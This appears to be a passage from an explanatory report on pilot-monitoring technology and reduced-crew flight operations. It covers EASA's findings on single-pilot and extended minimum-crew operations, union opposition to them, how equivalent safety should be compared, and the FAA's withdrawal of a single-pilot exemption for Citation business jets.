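Crews may have a reason to oppose monitoring even if nobody else can see their data. Managers who can measure spare capacity can protect it better, but they may also be tempted to use it up. In the earlier example, operator A could handle 25 more events an hour than the job required. A safety manager might want to keep that margin, while a finance manager might see room for more drones or one fewer operator.

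The case for smaller crews is serious. Samani and colleagues describe the cost of an onboard pilot as a significant barrier to new air services, including flights to places with poor service or none. If automation makes part of a flight safe with one pilot at the controls, the other could rest and might be more alert for the landing. Monitoring could also make current crews safer without removing anyone.

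EASA examined two ways of using fewer pilots on large passenger and cargo aircraft. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly alone for the whole flight. Both would use help from the ground and more advanced cockpits, and both would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

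The research, by an outside consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, found that equivalent safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits, even when the second pilot was only resting. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* dates the final report to 18 June 2025. The main concerns were fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), the loss of checks between pilots, physical needs such as toilet breaks, and how to detect incapacitation.

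A monitor could help with only some of these. If it found that the pilot at the controls was unfit, it would still have to wake the other pilot, who might need several minutes to become fully alert. Detecting that the remaining pilot was awake would not enable it to cross-check a radio instruction. Its reliability would also matter more with a smaller crew, because no colleague in the cockpit would notice a problem it missed.

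EASA has therefore turned to improving cockpits for two pilots. It suggests that a "smart cockpit" that monitors performance, alertness and incapacitation might later allow new kinds of operation, but only after the technology has proved beneficial on normal two-pilot flights. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that this shift effectively halted policy work on single-pilot airliners. EASA's position also means that successful monitoring would remove one of the obstacles to cutting crews.

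The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, argues that extended minimum-crew operations aim to stretch pilots' maximum duty times and that the industry intends single-pilot flight as the next step. The *Safety Starts with 2* campaign has gained support from other aviation workers, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation statement *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions' interest in protecting jobs does not weaken the argument that a second pilot can notice and correct things a monitor cannot.

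EASA's requirement of equivalent safety would not resolve the dispute by itself. Suppose monitoring and better automation halved the accident risk with two pilots, and removing one pilot then doubled it. The smaller crew would be as safe as today's, but passengers would lose the improvement they could have had with two pilots. A fair comparison would therefore be between the smaller crew and two pilots with the same new equipment.

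Permission to fly with fewer people also depends on operators following its conditions. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the change affects about 1,250 aircraft. The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the earlier rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). If a future exemption relied on monitoring the pilot, regulators would have to check that operators kept the monitor working and grounded the aircraft when the monitor failed.
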